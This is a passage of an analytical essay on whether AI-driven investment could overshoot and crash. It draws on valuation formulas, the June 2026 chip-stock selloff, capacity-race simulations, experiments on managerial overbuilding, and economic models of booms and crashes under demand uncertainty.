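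The one-third fall assumes that slower growth leaves D unchanged, but a firm that grows more slowly can usually invest less and pay out more. Damodaran allowed for this when he valued the Dutch bank ABN Amro. He assumed the bank would keep a third of its profits, enough to grow 5% a year if new investment earned 15%. By the same rule, if a firm earns 20% on new investment and its growth slows from 6% to 4%, its price falls from 17.5 times earnings to 13.3, a drop of 24%. If new investment earns only the 10% that shareholders require, the firm is worth ten times earnings at either growth rate. Slower growth therefore hurts shareholders most when they expect a firm's new investment to be very profitable, as many investors in AI do.

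The simple formula cannot value a firm that is growing at 20%, because r − g would be negative, and in any case no firm can grow that fast for ever. Analysts therefore divide the future into stages, a method that the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals, teaches in two-stage and three-stage versions. With growth of g₁ for n years and g₂ after that, the value today is

P = D/(1+r) + D(1+g₁)/(1+r)² + … + D(1+g₁)^(n−1)/(1+r)^n + TV/(1+r)^n

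TV = D(1+g₁)^(n−1)(1+g₂)/(r − g₂)

Here are the results for a firm that will pay $1 per share next year:

| Growth of payments | Discount rate | Value of a share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ten years, then 4% | 10% | $48.4 |
| 20% for five years, then 4% | 10% | $27.8 |
| 20% for ten years, then 4% | 11% | $40.1 |

If investors decide that fast growth will last five years instead of ten, the share's value falls by 43%, even though the firm's payments never shrink in either forecast. The firm would pay the same amounts in both cases for the first five years, so investors could not tell from its results which forecast was right until long after the price had fallen.

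### Chip shares on 5 June 2026

Broadcom (2026), which designs custom AI chips and networking equipment, reported on 3 June 2026 that its quarterly AI chip revenue was $10.8 billion, up 143% in a year and above its own forecast. It expected $16 billion in the following quarter, up more than 200% in a year. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, forecast about $56 billion for the 2026 financial year, up roughly 180%, and repeated his forecast of more than $100 billion for 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%*.

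Investors had hoped he would raise the 2027 figure. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* says the unchanged forecast disappointed those looking for signs that demand was still accelerating. If 2027 revenue were exactly $100 billion, growth would slow from about 180% to 79%, even though the yearly gain would rise from $36 billion to $44 billion.

Broadcom lost almost 20% of its market value over the next two trading days. On the second, Friday 5 June, the Philadelphia semiconductor index of US-traded chipmakers fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020. Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell about 6%, AMD almost 11% and Marvell 17%. The index was still up 73% for the year.

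The timing casts doubt on whether this is a clear case of shares falling because growth might slow. Broadcom published its results after trading closed on Wednesday, so investors could first react on Thursday. Reuters puts the index's loss over Thursday and Friday at 12%, which implies that it fell only about 2% on Thursday. Most of the drop came on Friday, along with other news.

On Friday the US government reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, more than double what analysts expected. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026) says this raised fears that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would increase interest rates. Investors also worried that the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would push up energy prices and inflation. Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo blamed the slide on "positioning rather than fundamentals",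 meaning investors had bought too many chip shares during the preceding rally.

Some of that week's news did concern AI's prospects. Uber had limited its employees' use of AI after spending its yearly budget for Anthropic's coding tool in four months. Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* also mentions large companies selling new shares to pay for expansion, which leaves existing shareholders a smaller part of the profits. It reports that most stocks in the S&P 500 rose on Friday even though the index fell, so investors were not selling everything.

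That pattern doesn't rule out interest rates as the main cause, because higher rates hurt firms with distant profits most. In the simple formula, a share priced at 25 times next year's payment falls 10.3% if r rises by 0.46 percentage points or if g falls by the same amount, so the cause can't be identified from the price alone. Broadcom's fall on Thursday is better evidence of disappointment about growth than the index's fall on Friday.

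### Backlogs, shortages and replacement

A supplier with a backlog of unfilled orders can keep its sales up after new orders drop. MarketBeat reports that Broadcom received more than $30 billion in AI chip orders in a quarter when it shipped $10.8 billion worth. If new orders had then halved to $15 billion, Broadcom could still have shipped the $16 billion it forecast for the next quarter and reduced its backlog by only $1 billion. But customers sometimes cancel or delay orders, and a backlog does little to protect the share price because investors can see orders falling long before sales do.

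Shortages can spread a fall in orders over several years. Suppose suppliers in the earlier example can deliver at most 180 units of equipment a year. Deliveries in years 1 to 3 are then 120, 180 and 180, because in year 3 the suppliers are still filling orders left over from year 2. If demand levels off at 500 in year 4, deliveries fall to 138. Without the shortage, they would have peaked at 240 and dropped to 100.

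A shortage also makes demand harder to measure. When capacity is full, sales may grow slowly only because customers cannot buy more, and the extra demand leads to higher prices or longer queues. Tinbergen mentions a colleague's suggestion that investment responds to what people want to buy at a given price, not just to what they manage to buy. If so, slower growth in AI sales during a chip shortage need not reduce investment.

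Replacement supports orders only as long as owners choose to replace their equipment. If all the owners in the example postponed their year 3 replacements by a year, orders would fall from 240 to 100 instead of to 180. Clark returned to this problem in *Strategic Factors in Business Cycles* (1934). Americans bought far fewer cars at the start of the Depression, because car owners can easily postpone replacing them. Even so, sales fell clearly below normal replacement only in 1931. A cloud company can likewise run old chips for longer, unless newer ones are so much cheaper to operate that waiting costs more than buying.

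Construction already under way can also keep investment going. In *Capacity, Capacity Utilization, and the Acceleration Principle*, Hickman (1957) studied 13 American industries and found that capacity in the growing ones usually kept rising when production fell. Projects started in good years often took another year or two to finish, and many firms remained optimistic about the long run. Equipment suppliers benefit from this continued building, but the owners may end up with capacity they cannot use. American steelmakers added capacity every year from 1930 to 1932, while the share in use fell from 61% to less than 20%.

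## How racing to expand leaves excess capacity

When a factory takes a year to build, a firm must order it before knowing how many customers there will be next year. Moxnes (2012), in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, compares capacity on order to water in a funnel above a glass. If someone stops pouring only when the glass is full, the water still in the funnel makes it overflow. In the same way, a firm that stops ordering when demand levels off still receives the capacity it ordered while demand was growing.

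The more a firm wants to outgrow its rivals, the more capacity it orders. Under the "get big fast" strategy, a firm cuts prices and expands early to win most of a new market, often accepting losses at first. It expects size to become an advantage because producing more builds experience sooner, which lowers its costs. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) simulated a market in which size does bring this advantage and found that the strategy can still lose money.

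### A race between two firms

In the simulation, two identical firms launch a new product at $1,000 a unit. Sales follow the pattern of consumer electronics such as camcorders, and 60 million households might eventually buy at that price. The number of new buyers per year is

N(a + β·M/H)

where N is the number of households that have yet to buy, M the number that already own the product, H the total, a the effect of advertising and β the strength of word of mouth.

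Owners tell others about the product, but each new owner is also one fewer potential buyer, so sales peak and then fall while ownership keeps growing. Suppose β is 2, and ignore advertising and price changes. When a tenth of households own the product, first-time sales run at 18% of all households per year. They peak at 50% when half of households own it and fall back to 18% when nine-tenths do. By then ownership has grown ninefold, but a factory built for the peak has lost almost two-thirds of its first-time sales. Replacement orders, at 10% of units a year, offset part of this fall.

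Each time a firm doubles the total number of units it has made, its cost per unit falls by 30%. After three doublings, the cost per unit is 34% of its starting level. Fixed costs start at three times variable costs, and a firm pays them on all its capacity, used or not, so idle capacity is expensive.

Capacity takes a year on average to adjust to whatever a firm decides it needs. Each firm forecasts demand by assuming that recent growth will continue until the new capacity arrives:

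Forecast = D·e^(gλ)

The firm takes the latest figure for yearly demand, D, and assumes it will keep growing at its recent rate, g, for the λ years that building takes. If customers ordered 5 million units last year and 10 million this year, the firm forecasts 20 million for next year. The forecast is right if growth is steady, and too high if growth slows.

An aggressive firm, which follows the get-big-fast strategy, wants capacity for at least 80% of forecast demand, and more if it thinks its rival is building too little. A cautious firm wants capacity for half, and accepts less if it expects a surplus. If two aggressive firms both forecast demand of 20 million units, each wants capacity for at least 16 million. Together they want at least 32 million, or 160% of the forecast. If they build it and demand grows by 50% but reaches only 15 million, they can make more than twice what customers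 will buy.

### How delay changes the pay-offs

Sterman and colleagues ran each combination of strategies for 40 simulated years. Orders peak after about 20 years in the slow market, where β is 0.5, and after about six years in the fast one, where β is 2. The medium market has a β of 1. The table gives each firm's total profit in billions of dollars, discounted at 4% a year:

| Capacity adjusts | Market | Both aggressive | One aggressive, one cautious | Both cautious |
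|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Slow | 3.2 each | 5.1 and 2.1 | 3.8 each |
| At once | Medium | 4.8 each | 7.3 and 3.2 | 5.7 each |
| At once | Fast | 6.5 each | 9.4 and 4.8 | 7.6 each |
| With a year's delay | Slow | −7.0 each | 4.8 and 0.9 | 3.5 each |
| With a year's delay | Medium | −11.1 each | 5.2 and 1.0 | 4.4 each |
| With a year's delay | Fast | −19.7 each | −1.7 and 0.2 | 1.9 each |

When firms can adjust capacity immediately, each earns more by being aggressive, whatever its rival does. In the fast market, a firm facing a cautious rival earns $9.4 billion by being aggressive instead of $7.6 billion by being cautious. Against an aggressive rival, it earns $6.5 billion instead of $4.8 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms choose to be aggressive and earn $6.5 billion each, although each would have earned $7.6 billion if both had been cautious. Even so, they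 never have idle factories, and they earn more in a fast market than in a slow one.

With a year's delay, two aggressive firms lose money in every market, and lose the most in the fast one. In the slow and medium markets, aggression pays only against a cautious rival. Sterman and colleagues describe the slow market as a prisoner's dilemma here too, but their figures fit a game of chicken better, because a firm facing an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion if it is cautious and loses $7 billion if it is aggressive. On these figures, a firm should be aggressive only if it thinks the chance of an aggressive rival is below about 14% in the slow market, or about 6% in the medium market.

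In the fast market, a firm does better by expanding cautiously, whether its rival is aggressive or cautious. When one firm is aggressive and the other cautious, both are short of capacity for the first year and a half, so customers wait and prices rise. Both firms keep expanding, but orders peak just before the sixth year, and the aggressive firm is soon using less than half its capacity. It does gain the intended cost advantage, with unit costs 57% below its rival's by the end of the simulation, but its idle capacity costs more than that advantage is worth.

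Aggressive expansion stops paying off when β exceeds about 1.3. Halving the time it takes to build capacity raises this limit to 1.9, and cutting the delay in market information from three months to about three weeks raises it to 1.7. Whether aggression pays off therefore depends on how fast demand changes compared with how fast firms can react. Sterman and colleagues also tried other assumptions, under which the limit ranged from 2.0 to less than 0.5, corresponding to sales peaks between five and 20 years after launch.

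The effect of learning strength on the limit is less clear. Sterman and colleagues write in their manuscript that weaker learning makes aggression safer, because prices fall more slowly and the boom is gentler. But they found the same limit of 1.3 whether costs fall 20% or 30% with each doubling, and a higher limit of 1.6 when costs fall 50%.

Several assumptions favour the aggressive firm. It cannot go bankrupt, its rival cannot copy what it learns, and it finds out about its rival's building plans within three months. The assumed building time of one year is also short compared with the industries that other researchers have measured. With more realistic assumptions, aggression would fail in slower markets too.

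The simulation models a durable product, so it fits chipmakers better than cloud companies. A cloud company's revenue need not fall when new customers stop arriving, but the company can still end up with excess capacity if it built for faster growth.

### People in the same position

The video-game maker Atari roughly doubled its sales every year, from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion. In 1983 it lost $539 million as its markets became glutted, and its owner sold it for debt and a minority stake, with no cash. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) uses Atari as an example of a common pattern and tests whether people can avoid it.

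They asked 122 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them business students, to manage a simulated firm for 40 quarters. Each quarter the students chose a price and a target for capacity, and capacity took about a year to adjust. As in the later simulation, costs fell with experience and word of mouth drove demand. A computer ran the only competitor, using simple rules. Each student was to play five games, in markets that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often customers replaced the product.

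Paich and Sterman compared the students with a mechanical rule that aimed for half the market, extrapolated recent growth, adjusted for unfilled orders and set a fixed profit margin. The rule earned more than the student in 492 of 565 games, and the students' average profit was less than 24% of the rule's. In the hardest market, where word of mouth was strong and customers rarely replaced the product, students lost $121 million on average while the rule made $229 million.

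One student's log of his first game, which Paich and Sterman call typical, shows how a player overshoots. He planned to grow as fast as the market. He then raised his capacity target to 500,000 units, then 1 million, then 1.5 million, vowing each time never to add more, and finally aimed for 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in the 12th quarter, but his capacity kept rising until the 18th, when it reached 3.7 million. By the 21st quarter he had lost $475 million.

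The students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first game to 63% in the fifth, although a table of estimates in the same paper implies −12% and 54%. They improved mainly by remembering roughly how large the market had been in earlier games. They got no better at coping with strong word of mouth or rare replacement, and they paid less attention to current demand as they gained experience. Relying on memory would fail with a new product whose market nobody has seen before.

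Paich and Sterman call their rule naive because it ignores both the competitor's plans and the coming saturation of the market. But they chose two of its numbers to maximize earnings in these same five markets, so the rule reflected information that students lacked in their first game. The gap therefore exaggerates how badly the students played. Even so, only 17% of them beat the rule in the fifth game, after four games of practice.

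The experiment only partly supports the 2007 simulation, whose firms overshoot because they expect recent growth to continue. The students' capacity targets hardly responded to growth. They built too little during the boom, fell behind on orders, and then cut capacity too slowly in the bust. People clearly overshoot when capacity takes time to build, but the evidence that firms extrapolate growth comes from other studies. Firms with professional forecasters may not do much better than the students. Sterman and colleagues cite a 1985 test in which ten popular models for forecasting sales of durable goods had an average error of more than 40%.

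Players also did poorly when their computer competitor was more realistic. *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War* (Langley, Paich and Sterman, 1998) repeated the game with more than 270 business students and executives, again against a single competitor, which could now follow its costs, pursue a 75% share of the market, protect its profit margin or respond strongly to the player's moves. Players learned little over five games and hardly changed their approach to suit the competitor. Many lowered their prices when they should have raised them, and raised them when they should have lowered them.

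Langley and colleagues judged that the best strategy resembled that of the competitor that protected its margin. That competitor sought only half the market and kept prices high, which slowed the boom and made the bust milder. After excluding flawed games, they had 253 players, only 27 of them executives, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced managers.

### Orders that buyers do not need

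A firm can also overbuild because its customers order more than they need. Suppose two buyers each need 60 chips, and a supplier with only 100 divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40. If the other then orders 90 too, each gets 50 again. The supplier has orders for 180 chips, but the buyers still need only 120.

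Buyers can also place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the orders they don't need, so each supplier counts the same demand. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate To Great Bubbles?* (Gonçalves, 2002) describes this happening in 1995, when personal computer makers could not get enough microprocessors from suppliers such as Intel and AMD. The suppliers took the extra orders for real demand and added capacity. Once they could meet demand, the extra orders disappeared, and the suppliers were left with unsold stock and idle factories.

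Gonçalves's mathematical model includes only one supplier and a milder form of inflation, in which buyers order further ahead when deliveries take longer. A shop that waits two weeks for deliveries keeps two weeks' worth of goods on order. If the wait grows to four weeks, it needs four weeks' worth on order, and the additional orders lengthen the wait again. In symbols:

Orders: R = d + (B* − B)/τ  
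Capacity: dK/dt = (R − K)/T

Here d is what final customers want, B is the backlog of unfilled orders, and B* is the backlog buyers want, given the wait they expect. K is the supplier's capacity, τ is the time it takes to adjust the backlog, and T is the time it takes to build. The supplier cannot see d, so it adjusts its capacity to match R.

In the main simulation, final demand rises by 10% for one year and then returns to its old level. The backlog quadruples, and the supplier's capacity grows by more than 30%. Three years after the shortage ends, capacity is still above its original level. Capacity would grow by 5% if buyers allowed only for the wait the supplier quotes, but by more than 65% if they competed fiercely for supplies. This magnification would add to the accelerator effect, which occurs even when every order is genuine.

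Building faster reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Gonçalves cut the building time in the simulation to six months, the backlog still doubled. Up-to-date information about delivery times made the problem worse, because buyers reacted to delays sooner. The simulation assumes that buyers can cancel without penalty, so deposits or binding contracts should reduce inflated orders. Where buyers can cancel cheaply, a long backlog of AI chip orders is weak evidence of how much computing final customers want.

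### Repeated busts in a growing market

The simulations so far contain one boom and one bust. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which busts can recur while the potential size of the market keeps growing. An AI winter is a period in which interest and investment in AI collapse, as they did in the 1980s. The model has ten related technologies, and each of them follows four equations:

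Supply: dx/dt = bz − δx  
Demand: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy  
Investment: dz/dt = αxy − cz  
Market potential: du/dt = σ·max(0, Σyₖ − y)

Supply x grows with investment z and otherwise decays. Demand y recovers towards a ceiling u and falls as supply satisfies it. Investment grows at a rate set by α when supply meets demand, and otherwise decays. Roman and Bertolotti call the ceiling u "market capacity", meaning the demand a market could support, not its equipment. The ceiling rises at a rate set by σ when demand for related technologies (Σyₖ) exceeds demand for the technology itself. For example, better chips can raise the ceiling for language models.

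A cycle can arise because successful sales attract investment, which adds supply until the available demand is used up. Sales then drop, investment and supply shrink, and demand recovers. Roman and Bertolotti first studied a single technology with u fixed at 100. With their chosen parameters, supply dies out if α is below 0.001, settles at a steady level if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and booms and busts forever if α is higher.

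A larger market is easier to destabilise. In the paper's formula, the value of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to the market's potential, u, and is about 0.51/u with the parameters used there. An α of 0.001 is far too low to cause cycles at a potential of 100, but is enough at a potential above about 500. The formula is only a rough guide to the full model, in which u keeps changing, but it helps explain why growth does not protect the market. After a bust, demand recovers quickly towards the higher ceiling and attracts another wave of investment.

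In the full model, with α at 0.001, all ten technologies reach a steady state if σ is also 0.001. If σ is 0.005, they go through irregular booms and busts that generally grow larger, while market potential keeps growing. Two runs that begin almost identically soon diverge, so even someone who knew the equations could not predict the timing of busts far ahead. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at lower values of α or σ.

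Some of this result follows from how Roman and Bertolotti wrote the equations, in which market potential can never fall. The demand that collapses, y, is closer to unmet demand than to use, because it falls when customers get what they want. In the full model, the busts eventually end because demand drops to zero. The model therefore supports the idea that a growing market can have repeated busts, but it does not describe a market in which use keeps rising throughout.

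Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate the kinds of behaviour the equations can produce and did not fit them to any data. They compare the full model with only one boom-and-bust record, which covers 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership often used for collectibles, between June 2017 and April 2021. The model's output resembles this record visually. They also discuss trends in processors and language models, but they relate these to a simpler model that leaves out investment.

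NFTs are a poor substitute for data on AI investment. A seller can create one without building anything, and many buyers hope to resell at a higher price, so sales can surge and collapse within months. Data centres take far longer to build, and their customers use computing rather than resell it. The NFT comparison therefore gives no estimate of how likely an AI bust is, how deep it would be or when it would come. Roman and Bertolotti say that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, and that they cannot predict its timing.

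Their policy advice is also hard to reconcile with the full model. They recommend slower investment and more sharing of technology, but faster diffusion between technologies sets off the busts in their example. They argue that open standards can spread links more evenly, so the market depends less on a few hubs. That is possible, but sharing technology would then have two opposing effects, and they do not measure which is stronger.

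### When the early expander wins

Aggressive expansion has worked in some industries. Sterman and colleagues name synthetic fibres, chemicals and disposable nappies, where costs fell steeply as firms gained experience, and video recorders and personal computers, which became more useful as more people bought them. Paich and Sterman list the last two among the products that went through boom and bust, so a firm can win a lasting lead even in an industry that overbuilds.

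Earlier economic theory gives two conditions for racing to expand successfully. The firm must be able to keep the benefits of what it learns, and its rivals must be willing to back down. A clear head start helps, because a rival that is already behind has less to gain from fighting. Sterman and colleagues accept both conditions and use their simulation to add a third, that capacity must arrive before the market changes much, so a firm that can build in six months can safely race in a market where a firm that needs two years would be ruined.

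The simulation also leaves out some things that would help an aggressive firm. Its firms have no other use for surplus capacity and cannot apply what they learn to related products, and the pool of potential customers never grows. AI firms are probably better placed on all three. For example, a chip bought to train one model can usually run another.

AI firms seem less likely to meet the conditions about rivals. With so many competing models available, a developer can hardly count on keeping what it learns to itself, and the hyperscalers' spending plans don't suggest that any of them is about to back down. In the simulation's medium market, expanding aggressively instead of cautiously gains a firm $0.8 billion if its rival is cautious but loses it $12.1 billion if its rival is aggressive. The exact sums mean little for AI, but the gamble is similar because a firm that expands early gains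 only if its rivals hold back.

Growing quickly can also damage the product. In *Limits to Growth in the New Economy*, Oliva, Sterman and Giese (2003) studied online retailers with a model calibrated to Amazon and the online book market. They argue that many internet companies failed partly because they grew too fast to fill orders or serve customers well. An AI company that signs up more users than its computers can handle runs a similar risk, so it has a good reason to build capacity early, but not to add customers faster than it adds capacity.

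Sterman and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm can let its rivals race and buy them cheaply when they fail. This works only if the rivals do fail and the firm has enough cash to buy them at a time when lenders are nervous. If a rival survives the bust with much lower costs, the cautious firm may have missed its chance to compete.

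## Crashes when nobody knows how large the market will be

In the simulations and experiments on overbuilding, firms and students ended up with idle factories because they misjudged demand. Several economists have shown that a crash can also happen when investors make the best possible use of what they know. If nobody knows how many customers a new product will attract, firms can find the limit only by building past it. Share prices rise as long as the product sells out and drop when it stops selling out.

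### Finding a limit by passing it

Joseph Zeira described investment as a search of this kind in 1987. Rob (1991), in *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty*, studied firms that enter a new industry in waves. Firms in each wave learn from the previous wave's profits whether the market still had room. Under the conditions Rob studied, entry slows over time and is always lower than would be best for society. One reason is that when a firm tests the market's limit, its rivals learn the result without sharing the risk.

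*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) applies the idea to share prices. In the simplest version, a company's dividends grow steadily until an unknown date and then stay level forever. While dividends are growing, the share price includes the value of expected further growth. When growth stops, the price falls by that amount, even though dividends never fall.

If growth is equally likely to end in any year, Zeira's equation for the price gives the size of the crash:

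Fall in price = a/(r + h)

Here a is the growth rate of dividends, r the discount rate and h the yearly chance that growth ends. With a at 6% and both r and h at 10%, the price drops 30% when dividends stop growing. If investors had thought growth was half as likely to end each year, with h at 5%, the price would drop 40%, because they would have paid more in advance for future growth.

If growth slows to a rate b instead of stopping, the same reasoning gives a price fall of (a − b)/(r + h − b). In the first example, a slowdown from 6% to 3% reduces the price by 18%, compared with 30% if growth stops. The difference is smaller for a fast-growing industry. If dividends grow 20% a year and there is a 20% chance each year that this growth ends, the price falls 67% if growth stops and 62% if it slows to 4%.

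Zeira wanted to explain why share prices after a crash are often still higher than before the boom. In Chile, an inflation-adjusted index of share prices rose from 100 at the end of 1975 to 1,020 in June 1980, then fell to 400 by early 1983. Zeira attributes this boom to financial deregulation, which brought in an unknown number of new investors. The example fits the theory but does not test it, because speculation in companies that really were becoming more valuable could produce the same pattern. Zeira accepts that mass psychology can make the boom and the crash larger.

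### Why optimism can grow with each success

Suppose the limit of a market is 1, 2, 4 or 8 million units a year, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The industry starts with capacity for 1 million and doubles it every year until it fails to sell out or reaches 8 million. Each unit of capacity earns $1 a year while the industry sells out, and nothing once capacity exceeds the limit. Investors value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

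| Capacity, all sold (millions) | Chance that this is the limit | Expected limit (millions) | Value of a unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.9 | $3.15 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.8 | $4.78 |
| 4 | 33% | 6.7 | $7.00 |
| 8 | 100% | 8.0 | $10.00 |

When the industry sells 2 million units, investors can rule out a limit of 1 million. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, and a limit of 2 million accounts for 0.2 of that, so the chance that the market is full is 40%. After sales of 4 million, that chance falls to 0.1 out of 0.3, or 33%. Each success makes the next expansion look safer, until the industry reaches 8 million and everyone knows it should stop building.

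The value of capacity rises because it becomes more likely to keep earning. At 4 million, a unit earns $1 now and has a two-thirds chance of being worth $10 next year, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 × 10 = $7. If the limit is 4 million, the price rises from $3.15 to $4.78 to $7, then falls to zero, and half of the new total capacity is idle. Investors expected the same return of about 11% every year, including the last. From the start, the boom had an 80% chance of ending in a crash, because only a limit of 8 million would have prevented one.

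The hazard rate is the chance that a market that has not yet reached its limit will reach it with the next bit of growth. Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, show that investors rationally become more optimistic as a market grows if their initial beliefs imply a falling hazard rate. Such beliefs make sense if "most new markets are duds" and a few become very large, since a market that has already grown is less likely to be a dud. Barbarino and Jovanovic also conclude that small, young markets are the most prone to booms and crashes.

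The hazard can fall even if it is constant in each market. Suppose half of new markets have a 50% chance of reaching their limit at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. Investors who cannot tell them apart estimate a 30% chance at first, 24% after one success and 19% after two, because the markets with low limits tend to drop out sooner. *Increasing optimism and demand uncertainty* extends Rob's model with such a mixture and finds that a boom always precedes the crash.

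A falling hazard is not enough to make share prices rise in Barbarino and Jovanovic's model. New capacity must also become more expensive as the industry builds faster. The 2004 working paper by Barbarino and Jovanovic sets this out in two equations:

Value of existing capacity: v_t = p + β·S_t·v_{t+1}  
Cost of new capacity: C(n_t) = β·S_t·v_{t+1}

A unit of capacity earns p a year, β is the value today of a dollar next year, and S_t is the chance that the market will absorb the next expansion. C(n_t) is the cost of a new unit when the industry adds n_t units. Firms build until a new unit costs what they expect it to be worth. Combining the equations gives v_t = p + C(n_t), so the value of existing capacity rises only if the cost of adding more rises. If building always cost the same, more firms would enter as prospects improved, and share prices would stay flat until the crash.

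In an extension of the model, a separate industry supplies the equipment. Its profits and share prices rise as its customers order more each year. When the customers discover the limit, they stop ordering, and a supplier with no other buyers loses its entire value.

### The fit to American telecoms

Barbarino and Jovanovic applied their model to the American telecoms industry, using data from 1971 to 2001, a period that ends with the crash. In the 2004 version, they assumed that the chance of the limit exceeding any size z is proportional to z^(−ρ), where ρ is a constant. This gives a hazard rate of ρ/z, which falls as the market grows. They set β at 0.9 to reflect the industry's risk and estimated ρ at 0.57.

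With ρ at 0.57, an industry with a capacity of 100 that adds 10 units has a 5.3% chance of passing the limit. At a capacity of 1,000, the chance from adding 10 units is only 0.6%. But doubling capacity has a 33% chance of passing the limit at any size, so the risk falls as the industry grows only if its percentage growth slows.

They chose the other parameters to match an average price-earnings ratio of almost 18, real growth of about 6% a year in the Nasdaq telecoms index, and the average growth of telecoms sales. The fitted model overstates early growth in two of the three series it was meant to match. It understates growth in all three in the late 1990s, so it misses part of the final surge, the most important part of the boom for a theory to explain. Matching the averages is also weak evidence for the model, because they chose the parameters to do that, and they set the year of the crash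 themselves.

The calculation also appears to contain an error. The paper gives a 96% chance that the market survives each year, but its stated inputs imply about 99%:

(1 − 0.056)/(1.06 × 0.9) ≈ 0.99

Here 0.056 is the average ratio of earnings to price. Over 28 years, a yearly survival rate of 96% implies a 68% chance of a crash, while 99% implies roughly 25%. Correcting the figure would also reduce ρ to about 0.15, because the paper estimates ρ from the survival rate. These numbers come from the working paper, so the published article might not contain the error.

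Evidence for the falling hazard is mixed. In an earlier draft, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2003) looked for when sales stopped growing in 16 products and 35 broader industries. In both sets of data, the estimated hazard fell at first but then moved up and down, and they called the evidence "not conclusive". They also found that telecoms prices declined gradually, whereas in the model the price collapses at once.

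Their most surprising conclusion is that telecoms capacity grew too slowly before 2000. As in Rob's model, a firm that builds gives its rivals free information about the size of the market. If firms had built faster, the crash would have come sooner, but everyone would also have learned the market's limit sooner. This conclusion depends on leaving out other reasons firms might build too much. Firms in the model are too small to compete for market share by taking one another's customers, and none overestimates its chances.

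### If demand slows but keeps growing

In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, demand never grows after the industry finds the limit, so excess capacity is worthless for ever. To see what difference this makes, return to the example with a limit of 4 million units and capacity for 8 million. This time, let demand keep growing from 4 million after the crash, and suppose nobody builds anything until it catches up:

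| Growth in demand after the crash | Years without income | Value before | Value after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | For ever | $7.00 | $0 | 100% |
| 5% a year | 15 | $7.62 | $2.06 | 73% |
| 20% a year | 4 | $8.97 | $6.56 | 27% |

The value before the crash is higher in the last two rows because investors know that a surplus would be temporary. Growing demand makes the crash much milder, but owners still lose a lot if they have to wait for demand to catch up. The calculation also assumes that the equipment stays useful in the meantime. A railway tunnel might survive 15 idle years, but an AI chip would be obsolete long before then.

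The limit on the market's size may also depend on what firms do. *Investment Dynamics in Markets with Endogenous Demand* considers products whose past sales create new demand, because customers learn about them or benefit when more people use them. Firms in that model are again uncertain about demand and invest too little. AI is probably somewhat like this, since a company that sees a competitor use a coding tool may buy one too. Cheap computing left over from a bust could then help create the customers that AI companies lacked before it.

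### When success makes a technology riskier

In theory, share prices can fall even if nobody has overbuilt and the technology exceeds expectations. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains that this can happen because the kind of risk a technology carries changes as more of the economy adopts it.

Uncertainty about growth can make shares more valuable at first. Suppose a company's payments to shareholders will grow forever at either 2% or 6% a year, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10%. Its shares are worth 12.5 times next year's payment if growth is 2% and 25 times if it is 6%, an average of 18.75. If growth were certain to be 4%, they would be worth only 16.7 times. Investors will therefore pay more for shares with uncertain growth, as long as they do not demand a higher return for bearing the uncertainty.

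Investors need not demand a higher return for the risk that a new technology will fail while it is a small part of the economy. If it fails, they lose a little on a few shares, and the rest of their wealth is unaffected. But once most businesses depend on it, disappointing results would reduce profits across the economy, and investors could no longer protect themselves by holding other shares. They then require a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for each dollar of expected profit.

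Investors measure this exposure by beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Suppose safe assets return 4% a year and investors require another 5 percentage points for a share with a beta of 1. If its beta rises to 2, the required return rises from 9% to 14%. For a company whose payments grow 4% a year, the share price falls from 20 times next year's payment to 10 times. Expected payments would have to double to keep the share price unchanged.

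In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is by watching it used on a small scale. They adopt it throughout the economy only if it seems productive enough to justify the cost and risk. Good results increase expected profits, which raises the share prices of firms already using the technology. Good results also make wide adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate. The effect on profits is stronger early on, but the discount rate can matter more as adoption approaches.

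Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulations in which a new technology had about a 2% chance of wide adoption at the outset. When the technology was widely adopted, shares in the new sector usually rose and then fell. The sector's beta doubled in the second half of the revolution, from 0.75 to 1.5. Investors could not have profited by predicting the fall, because they did not know which technologies would succeed. Across all the simulations, average returns matched what investors had expected.

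Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this work to AI and predicts that price-earnings ratios and similar measures will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. It says the models cannot show when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. Share prices can still rise while price-earnings ratios fall, if earnings grow faster than the ratios decline.

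### Evidence from American railroads and the internet

To study the internet boom, Pástor and Veronesi compared the technology-heavy Nasdaq index with shares on the older New York and American exchanges. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then returned to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta against the older exchanges doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Productivity growth across American private business, averaged over three years, rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Internet shares collapsed just before the wider economy seems to have begun benefiting from the technology.

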